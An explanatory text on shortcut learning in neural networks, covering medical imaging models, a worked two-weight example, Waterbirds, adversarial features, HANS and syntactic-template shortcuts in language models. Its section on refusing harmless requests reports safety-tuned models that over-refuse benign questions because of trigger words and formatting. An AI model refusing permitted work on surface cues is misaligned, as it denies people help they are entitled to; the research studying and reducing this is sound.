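Newer medical models learn from both images and text, for example by matching X-rays with radiologists' reports. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in one of these models, MedCLIP, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* They attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of its image network and trained them to detect a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The final probes had AUCs between 0.839 and 0.905 but were overconfident, meaning that the disease was less common than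 their predicted probabilities implied.

Among patients without a collapsed lung, the probes in the later layers were more confident when a drain was present. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, and suggest that scanner differences show up in earlier layers. The evidence is thin. Confidence here means distance from a 50% prediction, so it doesn't show that the drain pushed the model toward a diagnosis. The final probe's AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). In the scanner comparison for collapsed lungs, only four positive cases came from one of the two manufacturers' machines. Three of the five images the researchers picked out for closer inspection had a visible drain but were labelled "no drain".

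Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, also recovered traces of an image's source from such models, but had to use folder names in place of verified hospital labels. In both studies, the model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested more directly what models rely on. They took scans and photographs that showed an abnormality, such as a polyp in the bowel, and used an editing program to erase it by filling in that area. They then asked nine commercial models whether the abnormality was present. The models had answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original images, but they still reported the abnormality on 41% to 62% of the edited ones.

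A model might also change its answer because it detects the editing. To control for this, the researchers made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the abnormality intact. They subtracted the share of "absent" answers (or referrals) on these control images from the share on images with the abnormality erased. The result is zero for a model that ignores the abnormality or responds only to editing, and one for a model that always responds correctly. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, so their answers depended partly on the visible evidence. None of them reported an abnormality on a blank gray image, so the question alone was not enough to prompt a "yes", but the surrounding anatomy may have been.

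Some erasures were imperfect, but even on the 20 that specialists accepted, the models still reported the erased abnormality 43% of the time. After the researchers trained a small model on edited images, it reported only 9.6% of the erased abnormalities. This improvement did not carry over to unedited pairs of images from the same patient's colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, on which the model did no better than before this training.

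### When a cue is legitimate evidence

Some cues outside the diseased area are legitimate. Older people are more likely to get pneumonia, for example, and Jabbour and colleagues accept that a model may usefully learn a link that holds across populations. But a doctor who sees a positive result expects it to be based on the lungs. DeGrave told the Allen School that inferring COVID-19 from a patient's age is "not wrong per se", but that the association is unexpected and not transparent.

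Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether a model should use evidence such as the patient's age depends on how people use the model. If it makes the decision alone, it should use all the evidence that improves its predictions. If it advises a radiologist who already knows the patient's age, the radiologist may count age twice. Suppose a patient's age triples the odds of a fracture and the model's result already reflects this. A radiologist who then adjusts for age will have multiplied the odds by nine instead of three.

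They simulated this by combining the image model's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account and 0.79 for the patient data alone. In this simulation, double counting lowered the AUC, but adding the image model was still better than using the patient data alone.

Scanner type is harder to defend. A portable scanner indicates a sicker patient only because staff have already judged the patient too ill to move. In the hip study, hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, compared with 0.78 for the image model. A model that picks up these cues can score well by reproducing what staff already suspected. The link between scanner type and illness can also stop holding when the hospital buys new machines or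 changes who gets a portable X-ray, even though the disease is the same.

One solution is to give the model facts such as age as separate inputs, so that a doctor can see how much each contributes and adjust for anything unusual about the patient. But the image can still carry the same information. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks that could tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of at least 0.96. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) therefore measures how strongly a model encodes such an attribute and checks whether differences in performance between patient groups rise and fall with that encoding.

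## A two-feature problem and why training prefers the easier feature

The X-ray networks could often reach an answer in two ways, because the same image showed both the patient's lungs and traces of the hospital. A small calculation shows how training can lead a network to rely on an unintended feature even when the intended one always gives the right answer.

### Two weights, worked by hand

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1. The intended feature $x_1$ always equals $y$. The shortcut $x_2$ equals $3y$ in 95% of cases and $-3y$ in the other 5%, called the exceptions. The shortcut is less reliable than the intended feature, but its values are three times as large. The model is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the weighted sum used earlier for spam, without the constant.

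For one example, gradient descent on the log-loss pushes the weight $w_j$ by

$$\frac{y\,x_j}{1+e^{\,y f}}.$$

If both weights start at zero, $f$ is zero and the denominator is 2. The push on each weight is then half the average of $y$ times the feature:

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5 \;\text{ for } w_1, \qquad \tfrac12\,(0.95\times 3 - 0.05\times 3) = 1.35 \;\text{ for } w_2.$$

After one step of size 1, the weights equal these numbers. The model classifies an example correctly when $yf$ is positive. For ordinary examples, $yf$ is 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55, and for exceptions it is 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55. The model is therefore right on the 95% of examples that are ordinary and wrong on every exception, just as if it used only the shortcut.

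| Steps | Intended weight | Shortcut weight | $yf$, ordinary examples | $yf$, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |

The second step is much smaller. The ordinary examples now fit well, so the factor $1/(1+e^{yf})$ has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.01 for each of them, and they barely affect the weights. The push on the intended weight falls from 0.5 to 0.06, although the intended feature is as reliable as before. Most of the remaining push comes from the exceptions, which raise the intended weight and lower the shortcut weight. The model doesn't get every example right until the 23rd step, when $w_1$ first exceeds $3w_2$.

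### Memorizing the exceptions

This model recovers because it can fit the exceptions only by using the intended feature. If training continues, the shortcut weight levels off near 0.49 while the intended weight keeps growing, so the shortcut matters less and less. This follows from a general result that *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) builds on. When a weighted sum can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the log-loss approaches the *max-margin* classifier. Up to scale, this is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives $yf \geq 1$ on every training example. Here those weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$.

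A model that can memorize may learn a different solution. Suppose the training set has 95 ordinary examples and 5 exceptions, and each example also has a private input, which is 10 for that example and 0 for all others. A weight on a private input changes the model's answer only for that input's training example.

The intended feature alone would still fit the data, with a sum of squares of 1. But the smallest sum that fits the data is about 0.21, from a solution with a weight of 0.213 on the intended feature and 0.212 on the shortcut, plus private weights of about 0.14 in size for each exception and 0.015 for each ordinary example. This solution classifies all 100 training examples correctly. A new exception has no private input, so its $yf$ is 0.213 − 3 × 0.212 = −0.42, and the model gets it wrong however long training continues.

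Large networks can use accidental details of individual images as private inputs, even though nothing labels them as such. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The images are photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of places, with about 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst.

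In the 2020 experiment, the researchers used a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then fitted models to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of those numbers. They weighted the loss so that each of the four groups counted equally. A model with 90 combinations misclassified 26.6% of the worst group, while models large enough to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4%. The researchers also trained networks to classify celebrity portraits by hair color using CelebA, a dataset in which very few of the blond people are men. The worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for large ones. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the larger models.

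Small size is no cure by itself. When the loss counted every image equally, models of all sizes did badly on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for data in which the intended feature is noisy. A model that relies on that feature must memorize a fixed share of the examples, while one that relies on the shortcut must memorize only the exceptions. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut requires less memorization and therefore smaller weights. In their setting, with at most one exception per 2,001 examples, a sufficiently large model has an error rate of at least two thirds on its worst group, while a small model can have an error rate below one quarter.

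The max-margin solution depends on which examples are in the training set but not on their weights in the loss. This is why giving exceptions more weight doesn't help a very large model, while discarding ordinary examples does. In the worked example, keeping only 5 of the 95 ordinary examples reduces the model's weight on the shortcut to exactly zero. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, much lower than that of the best model trained on all the data.

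### Simplicity bias

The shortcut in the worked example had an advantage because its values were larger, but a feature can also have an advantage because it allows a simpler rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A simple feature needs only one cut point to separate the classes, while a complex feature needs several because the classes alternate in bands along a line.

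In one experiment, networks learned from data with one simple feature and many complex ones, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. Shuffling the values of all the complex features made no difference to the networks' predictions, while shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. This held even with 249 complex features.

The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The networks classified these perfectly using only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

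A network may lose nothing by ignoring a redundant feature, so Shah and colleagues made the simple feature right only 95% of the time and left the complex ones perfect. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature. They scored 98% to 100% on the training data but only about 95% on new data, which suggests that they had memorized many of the exceptions. Without the simple feature, networks of the same size learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The bias toward simple rules lowered the ordinary test score here too, although researchers often cite it to explain why networks generalize well.

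Researchers used these artificial datasets partly because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Researchers also have not agreed on what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several rival proposals, including features that vary slowly across inputs, features that a linear classifier can read from the network before training, and features that a short program can compute.

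### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of this difficulty by separating a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the worked example, the intended feature has a predictivity of 100% and the shortcut 95%, but the shortcut is more available because its values are larger.

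They generated data with an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, because that classifier may also use the shortcut to some extent. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but scaled to be 64 times as large, networks relied on it much more than the optimal classifier did, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. Linear models were nearly unbiased, like the two-weight model after long training, but adding a single hidden layer with a non-linear function was enough to create a bias.

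Their theory gives a formula for when this happens. Let $a_i$ be the scale of feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling, which increases with predictivity. For a wide two-layer network that replaces negative values with zero, the difference in reliance on the two features has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

The product $a_i\mu_i$ is the average of $y$ times the feature, the same quantity that determined the first push in the worked example. A large enough scale can therefore outweigh lower predictivity. The derivation needs several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure, so the result is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

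In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors each indicated the label, and found that a standard image network favored the larger shape even when its color was the less reliable predictor. On Waterbirds, as they made the background a better predictor of the bird, the network's errors on images where the two conflicted rose much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. When they shrank the background or removed its color, the network got more of these images right.

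The two quantities are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises when it correlates more closely with the label. It also found a second shortcut in Waterbirds. About three quarters of the training birds are landbirds, so a network can do fairly well by favoring "landbird" regardless of the picture. The measure failed to detect whichever of the two shortcuts the network learned later.

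### Which feature comes first

The worked example suggests that the network comes to rely on the shortcut partly because it learns the shortcut first. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved this for a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). In their problem, each input is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match (the "exclusive or", or XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases, and the remaining inputs are noise.

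Half the average of $y$ times the feature is zero for each of the first two inputs and $\tfrac12 - \lambda$ for the shortcut, so the shortcut's weights start growing exponentially almost immediately. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but from a much smaller start. Once the network fits the ordinary examples well, they produce little further learning, as in the second step of the worked example, and the network almost stops learning the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. Without the shortcut, the network would have learned the XOR rule by that point in training.

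The full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, the evidence is simulations and a simplified calculation. If the share was large enough, the shortcut's weights rose and then fell, and some neurons later learned the XOR rule while others kept the shortcut.

Li and colleagues' network similarly learned the color of colored handwritten digits early in training and the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images made it rely on color more. They argue that computing each training step from the whole training set favors shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches favors the intended feature. Smaller batches did reduce the bias in their experiments, but in their theory they assume that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on random batches,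 though large ones, and it still learned only the shortcut when exceptions were very rare. Small batches may help, but they can't be relied on to solve the problem.

### Equal scores, different models

Training doesn't always lead to the same shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained copies of the same model from different random seeds, and the copies did not all behave the same way on stress tests. The researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and the test score don't determine which model the training procedure will produce, so the result depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

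The two-weight model shows how this is possible. With weights of 1 and 0, it ignores the shortcut. A second version with weights of 1 and 0.3 uses both features, but $yf$ on exceptions is still positive, at 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Both versions classify every example correctly, so no test set from the same source can tell them apart. If the shortcut's values double, perhaps because a new camera produces higher contrast, $yf$ on exceptions falls to 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for the second version. It then gets all the exceptions wrong, while the first version is unaffected.

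Sagawa and colleagues trained two networks on the Waterbirds dataset, one in the standard way and the other with a method that minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Both fitted the training images perfectly.

| Training method | Average accuracy, test images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group loss | 97.4% | 76.9% |

The difference of almost 17 points barely affects the average because waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the images. This comparison changes the training method, whereas D'Amour and colleagues changed only the seed, but it shows that networks with similar averages can perform very differently on a rare group. The second method did even better, scoring 84.6% on the worst group, when a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly. The same penalty lowered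 the standard network's score to 21.3% because that network now failed on many of the rare training images as well.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background might never have learned to recognize the birds, or it might recognize them but give that information too little weight in its predictions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which explanation was right by training networks on Waterbirds images and then replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain gray.

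| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on an unusual background could classify the birds when no background conflicted with them. The researchers then replaced only the last layer of a standard network, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had done with X-rays. They fitted the new layer to a small set of images in which the four groups were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above that of a network trained entirely on balanced backgrounds. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with the common cases.

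Since only the last layer changed, the earlier layers must already have represented the bird well enough to classify it. The network may have learned to recognize birds from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple half matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves conflicted. Yet a new last layer could still classify the more complex half accurately if it showed a digit or an item of clothing. It was less successful with cars and trucks, unless the networks' training data had included a few images whose simple half did not match the label.

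So a network's answers can ignore a feature completely while its earlier layers still represent it. But in the case that LaBonte and Muthukumar proved, the XOR rule hardly develops anywhere in the network, so a new last layer would have little of it to use.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the improvement on Waterbirds but found the method less convincing on photographs of skin lesions. In that dataset, nearly half the harmless lesions had a colored patch beside them and none of the cancers did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64% to 86% but lowered accuracy on harmless lesions without one from 94% to 78%. The new last layer ignored neurons that responded only to patches, but it kept some that focused on the lesion when there was no patch and on the patch when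 there was one. Reweighting can't separate two features that share a neuron. Le and colleagues caution that the activation maps they used to inspect the neurons may be inaccurate.

The method also requires someone to know what the unwanted cue is and collect images in which it does not predict the label. Even with such images, the method may become less accurate when the mix of images within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that this kind of change substantially reduced the method's worst-group accuracy on colored digits.

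### Patterns that people cannot see

In the worked example, the shortcut is useless to a model that already has the intended feature. This is unusual, because intended features are rarely perfect. If $x_1$ were right in only 90% of cases, and its errors were unrelated to the shortcut's, the most accurate rule would be to follow the shortcut whenever the two disagreed. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a similar trade-off exists for a class of regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source.

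*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs are full of predictive patterns that people can't see. Its evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. The paper proposes that the alterations change real features of the data, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches in the network.

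They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is *robustly* useful if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst allowed small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

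A useful feature that fails this second condition is *non-robust*. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it rewards a model for using both kinds of feature. It doesn't favor the shape of a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a network trained to withstand adversarial changes. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced the same activations as the photograph in this network's second-to-last layer. The new images mostly contained features that the robust network used. A fresh network trained on them in the standard way was accurate on normal photographs and also fairly robust. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, the fresh network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both fresh networks were trained the same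 way, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes, removing the non-robust features also reduced accuracy on natural images, which suggests that those features carried real information.

The second experiment tests this more directly. The researchers altered each training photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labeled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images, and it performed well on normal photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained information about what real cats look like.

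This dataset had two versions. In one, the researchers chose each new label at random, so an image's visible content was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, they changed labels by a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. The second version is a harder test because a network that learned to call visible dogs "cat" would be wrong about every normal dog. Any success on normal photographs must therefore come from the faint patterns, despite the misleading visible ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also concludes from this version that networks can learn non-robust features even when the robust ones point to a different label.

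*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the journal Distill, suggested that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features, such as a weak outline of a cat. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of the 88% that a network achieved after training on randomly relabeled images. The true share could be larger, but this estimate leaves most of the accuracy unexplained by robust features. The objection is also weaker against the version with a fixed rule, where the strong visible features work against the correct answer.

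Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool a network without using any predictive feature of the data. A new network trained on these does not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, and that models will remain vulnerable as long as training rewards them for using such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* keeps both kinds of example and uses the name "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

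The patterns may also be more visible to people than the experiments suggest. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them.

The second experiment is still strong evidence that an unintended feature can be truly predictive. The faint patterns worked on photographs that neither network had trained on, so they were not accidents of one training set. The hospital markers, by contrast, stopped helping at the next hospital. More data of the same kind would not remove the faint patterns, which fail when somebody deliberately alters the image. Ilyas and colleagues add that if a network relies on such patterns, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails will make sense to people but leave out part of what produced the answer.

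## Language models that answer from sentence patterns and trigger words

Language models can rely on shortcuts as simple as the words two sentences share. In *natural language inference*, a common test of language understanding, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contained every word of the second.

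| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

The shared-words rule gives "yes" for both pairs. It also does well on MNLI, the crowdsourced collection of 392,702 training pairs that models usually learned from. In 2,419 of these pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first. It follows from the first in 2,158 of them, so the rule is right for 89% of them. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the shared-words rule and handle those exceptions with a second shortcut about negation.

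### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the rule gives the wrong answer for exactly half of the pairs. They wrote 30 sentence templates, covering three versions of the rule, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. In the first version, the second sentence reuses words in any order, as in the table above. In the second, it copies an unbroken run of words ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"). In the third, it copies a complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). Almost any noun in the vocabulary could plausibly go with any verb, so a model couldn't get the answer from how plausible each sentence was.

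The researchers trained four models on MNLI. One ignored word order, one processed words in sequence, one used a grammatical tree of each sentence, and the fourth was BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | HANS, rule is right | HANS, rule is wrong: any order | Unbroken run | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word order | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
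| Sequence | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Tree | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in each HANS column. BERT averages about 55% over the whole test, which could look like guessing if the two halves weren't reported separately. The pairs are also harder for people, but crowdworkers scored about the same on both halves (75% when the second sentence followed from the first and 77% when it didn't), so their mistakes did not come from this rule.

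BERT had probably learned the grammar it needed, since earlier work had found that it could match verbs to their subjects. It still scored 0% on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognize the birds but relied on the background.

Adding examples that break the rule to the training data helped a great deal. With 30,000 new HANS-like pairs, BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI. In another run, the researchers left out some templates, including passives like the first pair above, where the second sentence follows from the first, but kept passives where it does not. BERT's accuracy on the omitted passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive means "no".

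### Grammatical patterns linked to a subject

Later language models are much larger and follow written instructions, but they too can pick up accidental links in their training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a subject area and a *syntactic template*, a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. In their opening example, a model that answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical pattern.

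To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers took facts derived from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for example, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." They then fine-tuned three sizes of an open model, OLMo 2, which means they trained the existing models further on a smaller dataset, in this case 21,606 examples. In the test, the models had to supply the last word. The researchers varied the wording and moved facts into patterns that the training data had used for other subjects. The percentages below are for the versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

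| Wording | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93, 92, 94 | 42, 51, 40 |
| Synonyms | 91, 91, 93 | 40, 43, 42 |
| Antonyms | 90, 90, 93 | 41, 49, 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24, 22, 13 | 25, 27, 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53, 75, 84 | 44, 63, 50 |

The strongest evidence is in the first row. Putting a fact into another subject's sentence pattern lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 percentage points, even though the sentence still made sense and named the same things. Larger models were no less affected.

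The evidence on nonsense sentences is weaker than the Paris example suggests. With random words, the models gave the expected answer at most 24% of the time, even when the sentence followed the familiar pattern. They did much better with antonyms, but the antonyms didn't always reverse the meaning. The antonym version of the country sentence was "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", and lacking a detachment roughly means having an association.

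Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. They couldn't see which sentence patterns these models knew, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. When the task was to judge the sentiment of short messages and the instructions used synonyms, OLMo 2's accuracy was 85% on familiar patterns and 48% on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy fell from 69% to 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. Some of the drop is built into the comparison, because a pattern that is just confusing would also count as unfamiliar. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on the data in question.

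### Refusing harmless requests

Developers fine-tune language models to refuse harmful requests, often by showing them such requests paired with refusals. The intended feature is the harmful purpose, but the requests also share words and formatting. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a safety-trained model that refused to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?"

Kim and Kim traced part of the tendency to refuse harmless questions that sound harmful to the stock apology that opens most refusals in the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the refusals. When the refusals contained an apology followed by an explanation, the model answered 39% of a set of these harmless questions. With the explanation alone, it answered 71%. Removing the apology also raised the share of harmful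 requests it answered from 2% to 6% on one test, but the share stayed at 2% on another. Kim and Kim argue that when many different requests lead to the same sentence, the model learns to produce it in response to surface wording, and that an explanation of what is wrong with the particular request makes the model more likely to use the request's meaning.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the harmless parts of harmful requests in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs these with a refusal along with the harmful part. The researchers rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep the rest. A model trained on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers refused 71% of these rewrites, but only 45% of versions whose wording was furthest from the original.

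In another test, a fine-tuned model refused 95.75% of school mathematics questions, none of which it had refused before. Trigger words probably don't explain this, because such questions share little wording with harmful requests. The model may have learned to refuse anything that didn't resemble its helpful examples. Replacing about 22,000 general helpful examples with 248 based on the harmless rewrites cut the refusal rate to 0.99%. However, the model then complied with more harmful requests, for example 8.0% instead of 1.4% on one benchmark.

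Models that reason before answering have the same problem. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make reasoning models safer. The table shows how often three models refused harmless requests. The last column shows the rates with the paper's remedy added, which includes harmless requests built around the words that most affected refusals.

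| Model | Before safety training | After standard training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 1.67% | 74.33% | 31.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 3.00% | 42.33% | 20.33% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 12.33% | 34.00% | 18.67% |

From the training curves, Liu and colleagues infer that the 7B model first linked refusals to the formatting around a chat message, and then to sensitive words. By about step 100 it was earning nearly the maximum reward, so little training signal remained to move it toward using the meaning of the request. Learning in the two-weight model slowed for a similar reason once it fitted the ordinary examples.

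Another part of the remedy trains the model to respond consistently when it can't see the formatting. This did little to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which stayed at 70% without the added harmless examples. With ordinary fine-tuning on the 7B model, adding harmless requests built around randomly chosen words reduced refusals from 49% to 35%, while using the most influential words reduced them to 28%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having more harmless examples of this kind rather than from the choice of words.

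*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for why such refusals spread. It measures how similar two requests are to the model during training, and finds that harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful remain very similar throughout. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests therefore also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

### One word in a clinical prompt

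A shortcut can also produce a wrong answer that looks ordinary, which is harder for a user to notice than a wrong refusal. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge notes and asked whether each of 16 diseases was present. They asked every question twice with the same note, changing only the word in the prompt that gave the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for hypertension.

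The answer should have stayed the same even if a disease is more common in one sex, because the task was to read what the note recorded. However, a discharge note often reveals the patient's sex, so one of the two prompts may have contradicted the note, and this may have caused some of the changes.

Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings corrected fewer answers than it made wrong. Asking it to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of its errors but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong, although this count includes replies that gave no usable answer.

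The researchers' own method checks which answer the model favors at each layer. If the preference grows from an early layer to the last, the method strengthens it. If an early preference for "yes" fails to grow, the method pushes against it, and if the preference reverses, the method doesn't change the answer. This corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed when the gender word changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. Unlike the methods that retrained the last layer of an image network, this one works without anyone knowing the unwanted cue in advance, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

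### What broader training has fixed

These results may well understate how well current models perform. BERT's failure on HANS disappeared once its training data included enough counterexamples, and newer models have learned from far more varied text. The refusal and clinical studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters. In the refusal studies, the researchers had also fine-tuned the models on narrow datasets, so the figures do not measure how often the largest commercial models refuse harmless requests.

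Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models in November 2026, from GPT-4o to xAI's Grok 4.7, on sentence pairs like those in MNLI. They deleted all the nouns, which often leaves a person unable to judge the pair, and measured how much of each model's lead over guessing survived:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{score without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{score on intact pairs} - \text{chance}}.$$

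With three possible answers, random guessing is right about 33% of the time. A model that scores 90% on intact pairs and 62% without nouns therefore keeps about half of its lead over guessing.

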